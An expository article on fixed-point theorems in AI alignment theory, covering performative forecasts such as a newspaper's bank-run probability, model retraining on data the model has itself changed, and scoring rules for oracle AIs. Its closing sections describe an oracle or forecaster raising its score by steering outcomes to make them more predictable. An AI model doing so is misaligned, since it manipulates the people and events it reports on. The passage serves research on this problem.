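# Fixed-Point Arguments in AI Alignment Theory

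## What a fixed point is and what the main theorems guarantee

A fixed point of a map is an input that the map returns unchanged. If T maps each member of a set to a member of the same set, then x is a fixed point of T when T(x) = x. On the real numbers, squaring has two fixed points, 0 and 1, while adding 1 has none. Fixed-point theorems state conditions under which a map must have at least one fixed point. Economists use these theorems to prove that markets have equilibrium prices, and logicians use them to construct sentences that refer to themselves.

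Research on AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act as their designers intend, uses these theorems to study situations in which something depends on itself. For example, a published forecast may change the behaviour it predicts, a deployed model may influence the data used to train its successor, and an agent that can rewrite its own code has to judge the agent it would become. A theorist can describe each dependence as a map whose fixed points are consistent states. At a fixed point, the forecast stays accurate after publication, retraining returns the same model, or the agent leaves its code unchanged. Such a state may never be reached, or may be undesirable, and the theorems differ considerably in how much they help determine either.

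### The bank-run map

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give an example small enough to work by hand. A newspaper's AI publishes a probability p that a certain bank will suffer a run, and readers consult the figure when they decide whether to withdraw their money. The actual probability of a run therefore depends on the published one:

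f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

The product on the right is zero only at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, so these are the fixed points of f. If the paper publishes 0.1, the chance of a run is 10%, and if it publishes 0.9, the chance is 90%. If it publishes 0.5, the chance is 0.476, so the forecast is slightly too high. The residual of a point x is the distance between x and its image T(x), and it measures how far x is from being fixed. The residual of 0.5 is 0.024.

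Suppose that every morning the newspaper publishes the true probability that yesterday's figure produced, and that readers go on reacting in the same way. If it starts from 0.5, it will publish 0.476, 0.446, 0.410, 0.367 and, by the eleventh morning, 0.107, falling towards 0.1. If it starts from 0.7, it will publish 0.718, 0.738, 0.759 and so on, rising towards 0.9.

The slope of f explains the pattern. Near a fixed point, each application of the map multiplies the gap by roughly the slope there. The slope is 0.4 at 0.1 and 0.64 at 0.9, so nearby forecasts get closer to these fixed points with each repetition, and the points are called attracting. At 0.6 the slope is 1.225. A forecast of 0.61 becomes 0.6122 the next day, and the gap keeps growing, so 0.6 is repelling. It separates two basins of attraction, the sets of starting points from which repetition leads to a given fixed point. Every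 forecast below 0.6 converges to 0.1, and every forecast above it converges to 0.9.

### Theorems that proceed by repetition

Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who worked on the theory of agents at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sorts fixed-point theorems into iterative, topological and diagonal ones. Iterative theorems reach a fixed point by applying the map repeatedly. Topological theorems use the shape of the space and the continuity of the map to show that a fixed point must exist. Diagonal theorems construct one by giving a function a description of itself as input.

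Stefan Banach's 1922 theorem is the standard example of an iterative result. It applies to contractions. A map T is a contraction if there is a constant ρ below 1 such that the distance between T(x) and T(y) is always at most ρ times the distance between x and y. On a complete space (one with no gaps where limits ought to be, such as the real line or a closed interval), a contraction has exactly one fixed point, and applying the map repeatedly converges to it from any starting point. Each step is at most ρ times as long as the one before, so the total length of the steps is finite and the sequence converges to a limit, which T must leave in place. There cannot be two fixed points, because T would have to bring them closer together without moving either. After n steps, the distance to the fixed point is at most ρⁿ times the initial distance.

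Banach's theorem does not apply to the bank-run map as a whole, because 0.1 and 0.6 are both fixed points, so the map keeps them exactly 0.5 apart instead of bringing them closer together. The theorem does apply on the interval from 0 to 0.2, because f maps that interval into itself and its slope there never exceeds 0.745 in absolute value. For a newspaper known to start in this range, the theorem therefore guarantees convergence to 0.1.

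Yannakakis (2008) points out in *Equilibria, Fixed Points, and Complexity Classes* that convergence is slow when ρ is very close to 1, as it can be in problems about games. At ρ = 0.9999, the guaranteed bound on the error takes almost seven thousand repetitions to halve. Etessami and Yannakakis (2010) also note in *On the Complexity of Nash Equilibria and Other Fixed Points* that whether a map contracts can depend on how one measures distance.

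Alfred Tarski's fixed-point theorem uses order rather than distance. A complete lattice is a partially ordered set in which every subset has a least upper bound and a greatest lower bound. Examples include any closed interval of real numbers and the family of all subsets of a given set, ordered by inclusion. A map T is monotone if x ≤ y always implies T(x) ≤ T(y). Tarski (1955) proved in *A Lattice-Theoretical Fixpoint Theorem and Its Applications* that every monotone map from a complete lattice to itself has a least and a greatest fixed point, even if the map is not continuous.

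To prove this, let u be the least upper bound of all x with x ≤ T(x). Each such x satisfies x ≤ u, so x ≤ T(x) ≤ T(u) by monotonicity. T(u) is therefore also an upper bound, so u ≤ T(u). Applying T again gives T(u) ≤ T(T(u)), which means T(u) is one of these x, and so T(u) ≤ u. Hence T(u) = u. Every fixed point satisfies x ≤ T(x), so u is the greatest one. The same argument with the order reversed gives the least fixed point.

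Oesterheld and colleagues describe the bank-run map as monotonic, which is true except very near p = 0. Its slope is −0.035 at p = 0 and turns positive at about 0.007. On the interval from 0.01 to 1, the map is increasing and its values stay within the interval, so Tarski's theorem applies there. The forecasts with p ≤ f(p) are those from 0.01 to 0.1 and from 0.6 to 0.9, and their least upper bound is 0.9. The forecasts with f(p) ≤ p are those from 0.1 to 0.6 and from 0.9 to 1, and their greatest lower bound is 0.1. The theorem identifies these two bounds as the greatest and least fixed points, but it does not identify the fixed point between them, 0.6.

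Tarski's proof defines the fixed point as a bound, without repeatedly applying the map. Garrabrant counts the theorem as iterative because repetition can recover the result. The newspaper's forecasts climb to the least fixed point if they start at the bottom of the range (0.01, 0.081, 0.093, 0.097) and descend to the greatest if they start at the top. When a monotone map has jumps, an ordinary infinite sequence of steps may converge to a value short of any fixed point. *Constructive Versions of Tarski's Fixed Point Theorems* (Cousot and Cousot, 1979) covers the general case with transfinite iteration. This method takes the limit of infinitely many steps and then continues from there, which no physical process does.

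### Theorems that only prove existence

L. E. J. Brouwer's theorem requires much less. Every continuous map from a compact convex set to itself has a fixed point. In ordinary finite-dimensional space, a set is compact if it is closed and bounded. It is convex if it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. If any of the theorem's conditions is missing, the conclusion can fail. For example, a quarter turn moves every point of a ring, which is not convex because it has a hole, and adding 1 moves every point of the number line, which is unbounded.

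For the bank-run map, the graph of f shows why the theorem holds. Since f(0) = 0.081 is above 0, f(1) = 0.946 is below 1, and f is continuous, its curve must cross the line where f(p) = p at least once. The argument doesn't show where that crossing is or whether there are others.

In higher dimensions the standard proof, which Yannakakis sets out, cuts the domain into small cells. The domain is a simplex, the generalization of a triangle, whose points are lists of non-negative numbers that sum to 1. Each corner of each cell is coloured by a coordinate that the map makes smaller there. A combinatorial result called Sperner's lemma then guarantees a cell with corners of every colour. The map cannot change any coordinate by much inside such a cell, so every point there has a small residual. Finer cells give points with smaller residuals, and compactness ensures that some subsequence of these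 points converges to a true fixed point. But compactness does not identify the subsequence, so the procedure finds points that are almost fixed and proves only that an exact fixed point exists.

Logicians have determined how strong an assumption that step requires. *Constructive equivalence between Brouwer's fixed-point theorem and weak König's lemma* (2026) shows that the exact theorem is equivalent to the principle that every infinite tree of zeros and ones has an infinite path. The derivation from this principle first obtains points with arbitrarily small residual, so the residual's greatest lower bound is zero. It then uses an equivalent form of the principle, which states that a continuous function on such a domain attains its minimum.

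Continuity often fails when people react to thresholds. Suppose the central bank rescues the ailing bank whenever the published probability reaches 0.5, and the chance of a run is 0.2 with a rescue and 0.8 without. Then any forecast below 0.5 leads to a 0.8 chance of a run and any other forecast leads to a 0.2 chance, so no forecast is accurate. *A Generalization of Brouwer's Fixed Point Theorem* (Kakutani, 1941) handles such cases by letting a map assign a set of values to each point. The domain must again be compact and convex. Each assigned set must be non-empty, closed and convex. The graph must also be closed, meaning that if a sequence of inputs converges, and values chosen from their assigned sets converge too, the limiting value must belong to the set assigned to the limiting input. Under these conditions, some x belongs to the set assigned to x.

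In the rescue example, closing the graph puts both 0.2 and 0.8 into the set at p = 0.5, and convexity adds everything between them, so 0.5 becomes a fixed point. But the forecast is accurate only if the central bank tosses a fair coin when the published figure is exactly 0.5. Many of the fixed points that Kakutani's theorem guarantees depend on exact randomization like this. In a Nash equilibrium, for example, players may have to randomize with exact odds so that none gains by changing strategy alone. To prove the theorem, Kakutani chooses one permitted value at each corner of a fine subdivision, interpolates between the corners, applies Brouwer's theorem and takes a limit, so the proof gives no more of a method for finding a fixed point than Brouwer's does. Alignment theorists use both theorems. Brouwer's, for instance, supplies the prices in the construction of logical inductors, which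 assign probabilities to unproved mathematical statements.

### The diagonal construction

Diagonal theorems need neither distance nor order nor continuity. They need inputs that can double as functions, as programs can, since a program is a piece of text and programs accept text as input. Given any f, define

g(x) = f(x(x))

The program g takes a program x, runs x on x's own text, and passes the result to f. Running g on its own text therefore gives g(g) = f(g(g)), so g(g) is a fixed point of f.

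The equation follows by substitution alone and doesn't guarantee that g(g) has a value. With the bank-run map as f, a computer evaluating g(g) must first evaluate g(g), so it never finishes and never outputs a probability. The same must also happen when f adds 1 to a number, because no number equals itself plus 1. The construction becomes useful when f operates on descriptions, because f can then handle the expression x(x) without first evaluating it.

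The classic case is the diagonal lemma from logic, which concerns formal theories strong enough to express elementary arithmetic. The proof begins by giving every formula a code number. Take any property P of numbers that the theory can express. Let D(x) be the formula "P holds of the code of the sentence that results from putting the number x into the formula with code x". Let d be the code of D, and let G be the sentence that results from putting d into D. By the definition of D, G amounts to the claim that P holds of the code of the sentence that results from putting d into the formula with code d. That sentence is G itself, because the formula with code d is D. These steps can be proved within the theory, so the theory proves that G holds if and only if P holds of the code of G.

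The construction uses substitution, so no sentence has to contain itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Diagonalization Lemma* describes substitution as purely mechanical, so a calculation on code numbers can represent it, and that calculation can be expressed in arithmetic. If P is the property of coding a sentence that the theory cannot prove, then G is Kurt Gödel's sentence, which is equivalent to the statement that G is unprovable in the theory. The proof of Löb's theorem, which limits a theory's ability to prove that what it proves is true, starts with a different choice of P.

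G is a fixed point of the map that sends a sentence S to the sentence "P holds of the code of S", in the sense that the theory proves G equivalent to its image, though the two are different strings of symbols. The lemma does not determine whether G is true or whether the theory can prove it, since both depend on P.

### Why a small residual can mislead

Nobody observes an exact fixed point outside mathematics. A newspaper can at best establish that its published probabilities roughly match the later frequencies, meaning that the residual is small. Etessami and Yannakakis distinguish a point that is almost fixed, which the map barely moves, from a point that is near an exact fixed point.

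For a contraction the two go together. Let x* be the fixed point. The distance from x to x* is at most the distance from x to T(x), which is the residual, plus the distance from T(x) to x*. Since T leaves x* in place and contracts, that second distance is at most ρ times the distance from x to x*. Collecting terms gives

distance from x to x* ≤ residual / (1 − ρ)

Between 0 and 0.2, the bank-run map has ρ = 0.745. A forecast of 0.2 has a residual of 0.042, so the bound places the fixed point within 0.165 of that forecast. The true distance is 0.1. For a given residual, the bound grows without limit as ρ approaches 1.

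Over the whole range from 0 to 1, the bank-run map does not contract, and no such formula holds. A forecast of 0.75 has a residual of only 0.022, yet the nearest fixed point is 0.15 away. The gap can be much larger if readers are slightly calmer. If the chance of a run drops by 0.0223 at every published figure, the curve no longer touches the line f(p) = p in its upper half, and the only remaining fixed point is at about 0.067. A forecast of 0.767 then has a residual below 0.0001, so it is accurate for practical purposes, but the only exactly self-consistent forecast is 0.7 away. A newspaper that started at 0.9 and corrected its forecast daily would take more than three hundred days to get past 0.767, and its error would be under 0.001 for most of that time.

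For any one continuous map on a compact set and any chosen distance, a small enough residual guarantees a fixed point within that distance. With the original bank-run map, a residual below 0.01 guarantees one within 0.05. But how small the residual must be depends on the whole map, so a forecaster who sees only the residual does not know whether it is small enough. In general, even a tiny residual does not guarantee a nearby fixed point. Etessami and Yannakakis construct three-player games in which players can gain so little by deviating that writing the gain down takes exponentially many digits, yet some strategy's probability differs by nearly 1 from its value in the only equilibrium.

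Whether this matters depends on how the fixed point is used. For an accurate forecast today, 0.767 is good enough. Applying a theorem about the exact fixed point to a system that is nearly at rest also requires knowing how far the system is from that point.

### Existence, uniqueness, reachability, desirability

Anyone who appeals to a fixed point has to specify a map and show that it meets the conditions of a fixed-point theorem. This proves that a fixed point exists. For the bank-run map, continuity on a closed interval is enough.

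Guaranteeing that a fixed point is unique requires a further assumption, usually that the map is a contraction. If there are several fixed points, a phrase such as "the accurate forecast" may not refer to a specific forecast. The newspaper, for example, could publish any of three forecasts and be accurate.

Whether the newspaper can reach a fixed point depends as much on its procedure as on the point. Daily correction never reaches 0.6 unless it starts there. An analyst who knows f can find 0.6 by noting that f(0.5) is below 0.5 and f(0.8) is above 0.8, then narrowing the interval. A newspaper that learns f only by publishing would have to alarm depositors repeatedly to do the same. Daily correction can fail even when there is only one fixed point. If readers' reactions made the chance of a run equal to 1 − p, only 0.5 would be accurate, and a newspaper that began at 0.2 would alternate between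 0.8 and 0.2 forever. It would reach 0.5 in one step if it instead published the average of its last forecast and the resulting probability.

None of the theorems shows whether a fixed point is desirable. Oesterheld and colleagues use fixed points as their standard for honest forecasting, because a reader can rely on p when p = f(p). But they note that some fixed points are better than others, and suggest that one might consult such a forecaster only when there is a unique and desirable fixed point. The bank-run map does not meet this condition, because it has more than one fixed point. A newspaper that starts with a forecast of 0.59 ends up with an accurate forecast for a bank that will probably survive, while one that starts at 0.61 ends up with an accurate forecast for a bank that faces a 90% chance of a run.

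## Retraining a model on data it has changed

Companies that use machine learning correct whole models, much as the newspaper in the bank-run example corrects a single number each morning. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021) give the example of a bank that predicts which loan applicants will default and charges the risky ones more interest. The higher rate makes them more likely to default, and applicants who know about the model may rearrange their finances to look safer. Soon the bank's records no longer resemble the data on which it trained the model, so it trains a new one on recent records, which the old model's predictions have influenced. Perdomo and colleagues call predictions that influence outcomes performative, and study retraining as the repeated application of a map.

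### Stable and optimal models

A model here is a list of numbers θ, its parameters, which determine its prediction for each case. A loss function ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly model θ does on a case z, for example by squaring the difference between prediction and outcome. In ordinary machine learning, the cases come from a fixed probability distribution. In performative prediction, they come from D(θ), the distribution that results when model θ is deployed. The function D, called the distribution map, depends only on the deployed model, so deploying the same model twice produces the same distribution. Developers usually don't know D and learn about it only by deploying models.

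Retraining fits a new model to the data that the last one produced:

T(θ) = the θ′ that minimizes the average of ℓ(z; θ′) over cases z from D(θ)

The papers call this repeated risk minimization. A fixed point of T is a performatively stable model, which has the lowest loss of any model on the data that its own deployment produces. A performatively optimal model has the lowest average of ℓ(z; θ) over D(θ) when each candidate θ is judged on the data it would produce.

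Stability is much easier to check than optimality. As Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) explain in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a developer can check stability by refitting the model on current data and seeing whether the model changes. To confirm that a model is optimal, the developer would need to know what data every other model would have produced. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data at a stable point never give the developer a reason to change the model, even if another model would do better.

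In a biased-coin example, each case has a feature X, either 1 or −1, and an outcome Y, either 1 or 0. The model predicts that Y is 1 with probability 1/2 + θX, while the true probability is 1/2 + μX + εθX. The term εθX is the effect of the prediction on the outcome. With μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.1, fitting the model would give θ = 0.2 if the prediction had no effect. Because it does, the best fit to the data from model θ is 0.2 + 0.1θ, so retraining from 0.2 gives 0.22, then 0.222 and so on. The sequence converges to 0.2/0.9, or about 0.222, which is the stable model because retraining leaves it unchanged.

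The optimal model is 0.25. Its average squared loss on its own data is 0.2000, compared with 0.2006 for the stable model. When X = 1, the stable model correctly predicts a 72.2% chance that Y is 1, while the optimal model predicts 75% when the true chance is 72.5%. The optimal model still has lower loss because exaggerated predictions push the true chance further from 50%, which makes outcomes easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish learning, which reduces loss by fitting the data better, from steering, which reduces loss by making the data easier to predict.

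Steering matters more when feedback is stronger. With μ = 0.1, ε = 0.75, and θ limited to the range from 0 to 0.5 so that all probabilities stay between 0 and 1, the stable model is θ = 0.4. It correctly predicts chances of 90% and 10%, and its loss is 0.09. The optimal model is θ = 0.5. It predicts chances of 100% and 0%, which are nearly correct because the true chances become 97.5% and 2.5%, and its loss is only 0.025. If the outcomes are people's choices, the optimal model lowers its loss by making those choices more extreme.

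### When retraining is a contraction

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if the loss and the distribution map meet three conditions:

- The loss is strongly convex in θ. It curves upward in every direction at least as much as a parabola with second derivative γ, where γ is above 0.
- The loss is smooth. Its gradient, which records how the loss changes with θ, changes by at most β times the distance that a data point moves.
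- The distribution map is ε-sensitive. The distance between D(θ) and D(φ) is at most ε times the distance between θ and φ. Distance between distributions here means the least average distance over which one must move probability to turn one distribution into the other.

The sensitivity ratio ρ = εβ/γ combines the three constants. It compares how strongly the model shifts its data with how sharply the loss curves. The theorem states that

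distance from T(θ) to T(φ) ≤ ρ × distance from θ to φ

When ρ is below 1, T is therefore a contraction. By Banach's theorem there is exactly one stable model, and after t rounds of retraining the distance to it is at most ρᵗ times the initial distance.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give a short proof. Let a = T(θ) and b = T(φ) be the models that retraining produces from θ and φ. They multiply the average gradient at b by the vector b − a, which gives the rate at which the loss rises at b in the direction away from a, times the distance |b − a|. On the data from φ, this product is at most zero, because b is the minimizer and moving from b towards a cannot lower the loss. On the data from θ, a is the minimizer, so strong convexity makes the product at least γ|b − a|². The two products therefore differ by at least γ|b − a|². They differ only because the data differ, and smoothness and sensitivity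 together limit that difference to εβ|θ − φ||b − a|. Hence γ|b − a|² ≤ εβ|θ − φ||b − a|, and dividing both sides by γ|b − a| gives the theorem.

The speed of convergence depends heavily on ρ. Cutting the error a hundredfold takes 7 rounds at ρ = 0.5, 44 at ρ = 0.9 and 459 at ρ = 0.99. For a bank that retrains every month, 459 rounds would take more than 38 years. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) constructs a case in which plain retraining converges no faster than ρᵗ, so a better proof would not improve these figures.

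Retraining can fail if any of the conditions is not met. Suppose θ lies between −1 and 1, the loss is yθ, and the outcome y equals εθ. This loss has no curvature in θ. The model θ = 0 is stable, but from any other starting point retraining jumps between −1 and 1 forever, however small ε is. Now suppose the loss is (y − θ)², θ can be any number, and the outcome is 1 + εθ. Then T(θ) = 1 + εθ and ρ = ε. At ε = 1, each round of retraining adds 1, so no stable model exists. At ε = 2, the only stable model is −1, but it is repelling, so retraining from 0 gives 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on.

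Weaker assumptions are enough to show that a stable model exists. If the parameters lie in a compact convex set and the loss is convex and continuous, there is a stable model for any finite sensitivity. The best fits to a given dataset then form a convex set, so Kakutani's theorem applies. There may be several fixed points, and retraining may not reach any of them.

The contraction theorem also assumes unlimited data in every round. With finite samples, Perdomo and colleagues needed ρ to be below 1/2, and the number of samples they needed grew exponentially with the number of features. Later results that Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe removed both restrictions. Training converges when ρ is below 1, even if the developer deploys a new model after every data point, as long as the gradients are not too noisy and the adjustments shrink at the right rate.

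Retraining sometimes converges outside the range that the theorems cover. Perdomo and colleagues used 18,357 real credit records to simulate a lender whose applicants could alter three of ten features, such as their number of open credit lines. Retraining settled within a few rounds when applicants changed these features slightly, and failed to converge when they changed them a lot. The researchers also tested a method that takes one small gradient step per deployment. This method also converged when the changes were small, even though every setting they tested exceeded the limit in their theorem for it.

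When retraining converges, the result may not be close to optimal. If moving a data point by some distance changes the loss by at most L times that distance, every stable model is within 2Lε/γ of every optimal one. This bound is useful when feedback is weak. In the coin example with ε = 0.75, ρ is 0.75 and retraining converges, but the bound is larger than the whole range of θ, so it gives no information.

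### A threshold with no stable model

The distribution map can also be discontinuous. Suppose a model is a single number θ between 0 and 1, which it predicts for everyone, and the outcome is 0 if θ exceeds 1/2 and 1 otherwise. With squared loss, retraining sets θ to the outcome just observed. A model that predicts 0 produces the outcome 1, so the next model predicts 1, which produces the outcome 0. No stable model exists, and retraining alternates between 0 and 1 forever, with the maximum loss of 1 in every round. The optimal model is 1/2, with a loss of 1/4, but retraining it would give 1 and start the alternation.

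Many institutions use thresholds like this to act on predictions. Banks grant a loan if the predicted risk of default is low enough. Doctors treat patients whose predicted risk of disease is high enough. Some public schools give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) cites data from Wisconsin in which the actual chance of graduating jumps at the cutoff. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) cites similar evidence from medicine and online search.

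The distribution map can be continuous even when people act on a threshold, contrary to the claim that it never is. If students' predicted chances vary smoothly across the population, a slight change to the model moves only a few students across the cutoff, so the distribution changes only slightly. In the example above, the map jumps because everyone has the same prediction and crosses the threshold together. Thresholds therefore disrupt stability most when many people have nearly identical predictions. A continuous map may still be too sensitive for ρ to be below 1. A random choice among several models, known as a stable mixture, can restore a weaker kind of stability even when the map jumps.

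### Strong feedback and regularization

On many platforms, the model's influence on its data is too strong for the contraction theorem. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, studies this case with a model simple enough to solve exactly. A video platform predicts how long visitors will watch each video x, and shows videos with high predictions more prominently. If h(x) is the current prediction, the average watch time is

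a·q(x) + b·h(x)

Here q(x) is a stable signal that the platform doesn't influence, such as the video's quality. The strength of that signal is a, and the strength of the feedback is b. The values can be negative if the platform measures them relative to an average.

With squared loss, the best prediction for each video is its average watch time, so T(h) = a·q + b·h. This map is affine, meaning that it is a constant term plus a multiple of the input. Deployment may also change how often each video appears, but this doesn't affect T as long as every video still appears sometimes, because the platform fits a separate prediction for each one. The fixed point is a/(1 − b) times q, and each round multiplies the distance to it by b. If quality accounts for a tenth of watch time and the platform's own ranking for nine tenths (a = 0.1, b = 0.9), retraining still converges to predictions exactly equal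 to q.

With a = 1 and b = 3, retraining from zero gives q, 4q, 13q, 40q and so on. The model −q/2 is stable but repelling, and it ranks the videos in reverse order of quality. Its predictions are still accurate, because when the platform predicts −q/2, watch time averages q − 3q/2 = −q/2.

Hardt makes retraining converge by regularization, which means adding a penalty for large predictions to the loss. With a penalty of δ times the squared prediction, the update becomes

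T(h) = (a·q + b·h)/(1 + δ)

Retraining now converges from every starting point if |b| < 1 + δ, and the limit is aq/(1 + δ − b). For a = 1, b = 3 and δ = 6, the limit is q/4. Each round multiplies the distance to this limit by 3/7, so the first three rounds of retraining from zero give about 0.14q, 0.20q and 0.23q.

The penalty changes the map and moves its fixed point. The old fixed point, −q/2, remains the only stable model for the original loss, and is as repelling as before under the original update. At the new fixed point, the platform predicts q/4 while watch time averages q + 3q/4 = 7q/4, so the predictions are too small by a factor of seven and are useful only for ranking. Their size depends more on the platform's choice of penalty than on the videos. With a penalty of 2.1, for example, the fixed point would be 10q. Hardt therefore presents retraining as finding the direction of the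 signal rather than its size.

Hardt also shows that multiplying the regularized model by (1 + δ − b)/(1 − b) recovers the original performatively stable model. In the example this factor is −2, which turns q/4 back into −q/2 and reverses the ranking. Whenever b exceeds 1, the two models rank the videos in opposite orders, and a platform that wants to recommend good videos should prefer the regularized one.

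A platform can estimate b before retraining converges, because each change to the model is b/(1 + δ) times the previous change. Three successive models are enough to calculate both b and the original stable model. This works only if the audience's response keeps the same form over time, because otherwise the ratio of successive changes would also reflect changes in the response.

The preserved ranking also depends on feedback being equally strong for all videos. Suppose a·q is 1 for one video and 0.8 for another, and the feedback is 1 and 3, respectively. With a penalty of 6, retraining converges to 1/6 for the first and 0.8/4 = 0.2 for the second, so the worse video ranks higher.

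Hardt's second method, for platforms that need only a ranking, is to rescale the predictions to a fixed overall size after every round. When feedback is positive and equal for all videos, the predictions then converge to the direction of q however strong the feedback is, unless they start in exactly the opposite direction. Convergence slows as the feedback grows relative to the signal.

### Convergence near and beyond ρ = 1

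Other recent work relaxes the condition on ρ without changing the loss. The condition can be too strict when part of the data does not react to the model. *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) shows that if a share of at least α of the data is unaffected, the contraction factor falls from ρ to (1 − α)ρ. For example, if half the data is unaffected, retraining converges at ρ = 1.5, and the distance to the stable model shrinks by at least a quarter each round.

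Developers can also reuse old data. Khorsandi and colleagues train each model on an equal mix of the last two datasets. This helps, for example, when retraining overshoots, as with the earlier newspaper whose forecasts alternate between 0.2 and 0.8. If the newspaper instead publishes the average of the last two results, its forecasts run 0.2, 0.8, 0.5, 0.35, 0.575, 0.5375 and converge to 0.5.

Khorsandi and colleagues prove their result under somewhat different conditions from those above. They assume the loss is strongly convex in the predictions instead of the parameters. Mixing two datasets then raises the limit on their version of the sensitivity ratio from 1 to about 1.155. They also prove that, under the original conditions, in some cases no weighting of past datasets makes the error shrink faster than (ρ/2)ᵗ, so reusing data cannot guarantee convergence once ρ reaches 2. At ρ = 0.99,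 this bound would allow the error to fall a hundredfold in about 7 rounds instead of 459, but they do not show that any weighting is that fast.

Slow convergence just below ρ = 1 has a different remedy. In *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops*, Farina and Perdomo choose each deployment to be as informative as possible, instead of deploying whatever model retraining returns. After each deployment, their algorithm discards many alternatives that would have done no better on the resulting data, roughly those on one side of the deployed model in parameter space. It then deploys a model from the middle of the remaining region and repeats. Finally, it calculates weights for all the deployed models, and their weighted average is approximately stable if ρ is at most 1. The number of deployments doesn't grow as ρ approaches 1, and the method works even at ρ = 1, which no earlier method using finite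 samples could do. For ρ clearly above 1, finding a single stable model is PPAD-hard, so there is probably no efficient general method.

Farina and Perdomo require the parameters to lie in a bounded set, so their guarantee that an approximately stable model exists at ρ = 1 does not contradict the example in which retraining adds 1 forever. If θ cannot exceed 10, retraining in that example stops at 10, which becomes the stable model.

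The number of deployments the new method needs grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, whereas the guarantee for plain retraining doesn't depend on model size. At ρ = 0.99, the new method can save a lot of time for a credit-scoring formula with ten parameters, but it could require more than a billion deployments for a model with a billion parameters.

The method also counts a model as approximately stable if refitting it on its own data would lower its average loss by no more than a small amount η. Because the loss is strongly convex, retraining would then move the parameters by at most √(2η/γ). The distance they move is the model's residual, so by the bound from the previous section, the model is within √(2η/γ)/(1 − ρ) of the exact stable model. At ρ = 0.99 this is a hundred times the bound on the residual, and at ρ = 1 the formula gives no bound.

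## Forecasts that affect what they forecast

Economists encountered the same feedback much earlier, in single forecasts about a whole economy rather than a lender's thousands of predictions about individual borrowers. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount, Oskar Morgenstern, who later co-founded game theory, argued in 1928 that statistics and economic theory alone could not make economic forecasting possible. He reasoned that any forecast with enough authority would cause economic activity that changed the outcome. Two papers published in 1954 argued in response that a forecast can allow for its own effect and still come true.

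### The 1954 existence results

In *The Predictability of Social Events*, Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) distinguished private forecasts, which don't influence events, from public ones, which can. Their main example was the price of a commodity whose suppliers act on the price they expect. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) summarizes their model as a function R, where R(P) is the price that results when forecasters publish P. A correct public forecast is a fixed point of R, and one exists if R is continuous and bounded.

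Herbert Simon applied the same idea to elections. Some voters switch to the candidate a forecast shows ahead (the bandwagon effect) and others to the one behind (the underdog effect), so a candidate's share of the vote depends on the published share. Both shares lie between 0 and 1. If the dependence is continuous, Brouwer's theorem guarantees that some forecast will come true if published, for the same reason that the bank-run curve has to cross the line f(p) = p. Suppose a candidate wins 60% of the vote when the forecast shows a tie, and loses 0.3 points for every point the forecast is above 50%. Publishing a forecast of 60% then leads to a result of 57%, but a forecast of 57.7% comes true.

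Continuity is an idealization, since votes come in whole numbers. This matters little in a large electorate unless many voters react to the same threshold, because a nearly continuous response still leaves some forecast nearly correct. A more serious objection is that the pollster has to know the response function. Palacio-Vera points out that this includes knowing how far people will believe the forecast, because each level of belief leads to a different correct forecast. In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) studied a richer model, a whole exchange economy under uncertainty. He found that a statistically correct public forecast may not exist even if the economy is otherwise well behaved, unless the forecast relies on a very narrow class of data.

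*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) gives an efficient method for finding forecasts without knowing the response function, even if that function is discontinuous. The method lets the forecaster randomize and replaces the fixed-point requirement with a weaker one. Forecasts must match outcomes on average, both overall and when a chosen set of tests gives some cases more weight than others. In the earlier rescue example, publishing 0.5 cuts the chance of a run from 0.8 to 0.2. If a newspaper published 0.499 and 0.5 equally often, runs would follow half of its forecasts, in line with its average forecast, although each forecast would differ from the actual chance of a run by about 0.3. The paper also shows that forecasts can pass every test of this kind and still explain none of the variation in outcomes.

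### Oracle AI and proper scoring rules

The question returned in AI safety through a proposal to limit a powerful system's actions to answering questions. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) discuss such a system, called an oracle AI, in *Thinking inside the box*. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) note in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* that even a perfectly contained oracle can affect the world through its answers. If an oracle predicts that a stock will rise, investors may buy it and push up the price. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider the worst questions to be those where an answer can make an unlikely outcome likely, because the oracle then determines the outcome more than it describes it.

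Whether an oracle would exploit this depends partly on how its developers reward it. An obvious choice is a proper scoring rule, which pays a forecaster according to the forecast and the outcome, and pays most on average for honest probabilities. A strictly proper rule pays less for anything else. Under the quadratic score, the payment is twice the probability given to the actual outcome, minus the sum of the squares of all the forecast probabilities. If a forecaster reports probability p for a bank run whose true probability is q, the expected score is

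S(p, q) = q² + (1 − q)² − 2(p − q)²

The first two terms measure how predictable the outcome is. They add up to 1 if the outcome is certain and to 0.5 if it is a coin toss. The last term is a penalty for inaccuracy. If the forecast can't change q, the forecaster controls only the penalty, and the best report is p = q. The logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, is also strictly proper. Developers use it to train language models.

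In an early paper on scoring rules (1956), John McCarthy explicitly assumed that the forecaster cannot influence the event. This assumption fails if the event's probability q depends on the forecast p, so that q = f(p). The forecaster can then also raise the score by steering, which means making the outcome more predictable.

### Why the best report is usually not self-consistent

Oesterheld and colleagues study a forecaster that knows f and chooses the performatively optimal report, the p that maximizes S(p, f(p)). They ask whether this report is also self-consistent, meaning that f(p) = p.

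The answer comes from a general formula for proper scoring rules. Let G(p) be the expected score of an honest forecast p, so that G(p) = S(p, p), and let g be the slope of G. For two outcomes, every differentiable strictly proper rule has the form

S(p, q) = G(p) + g(p)(q − p)

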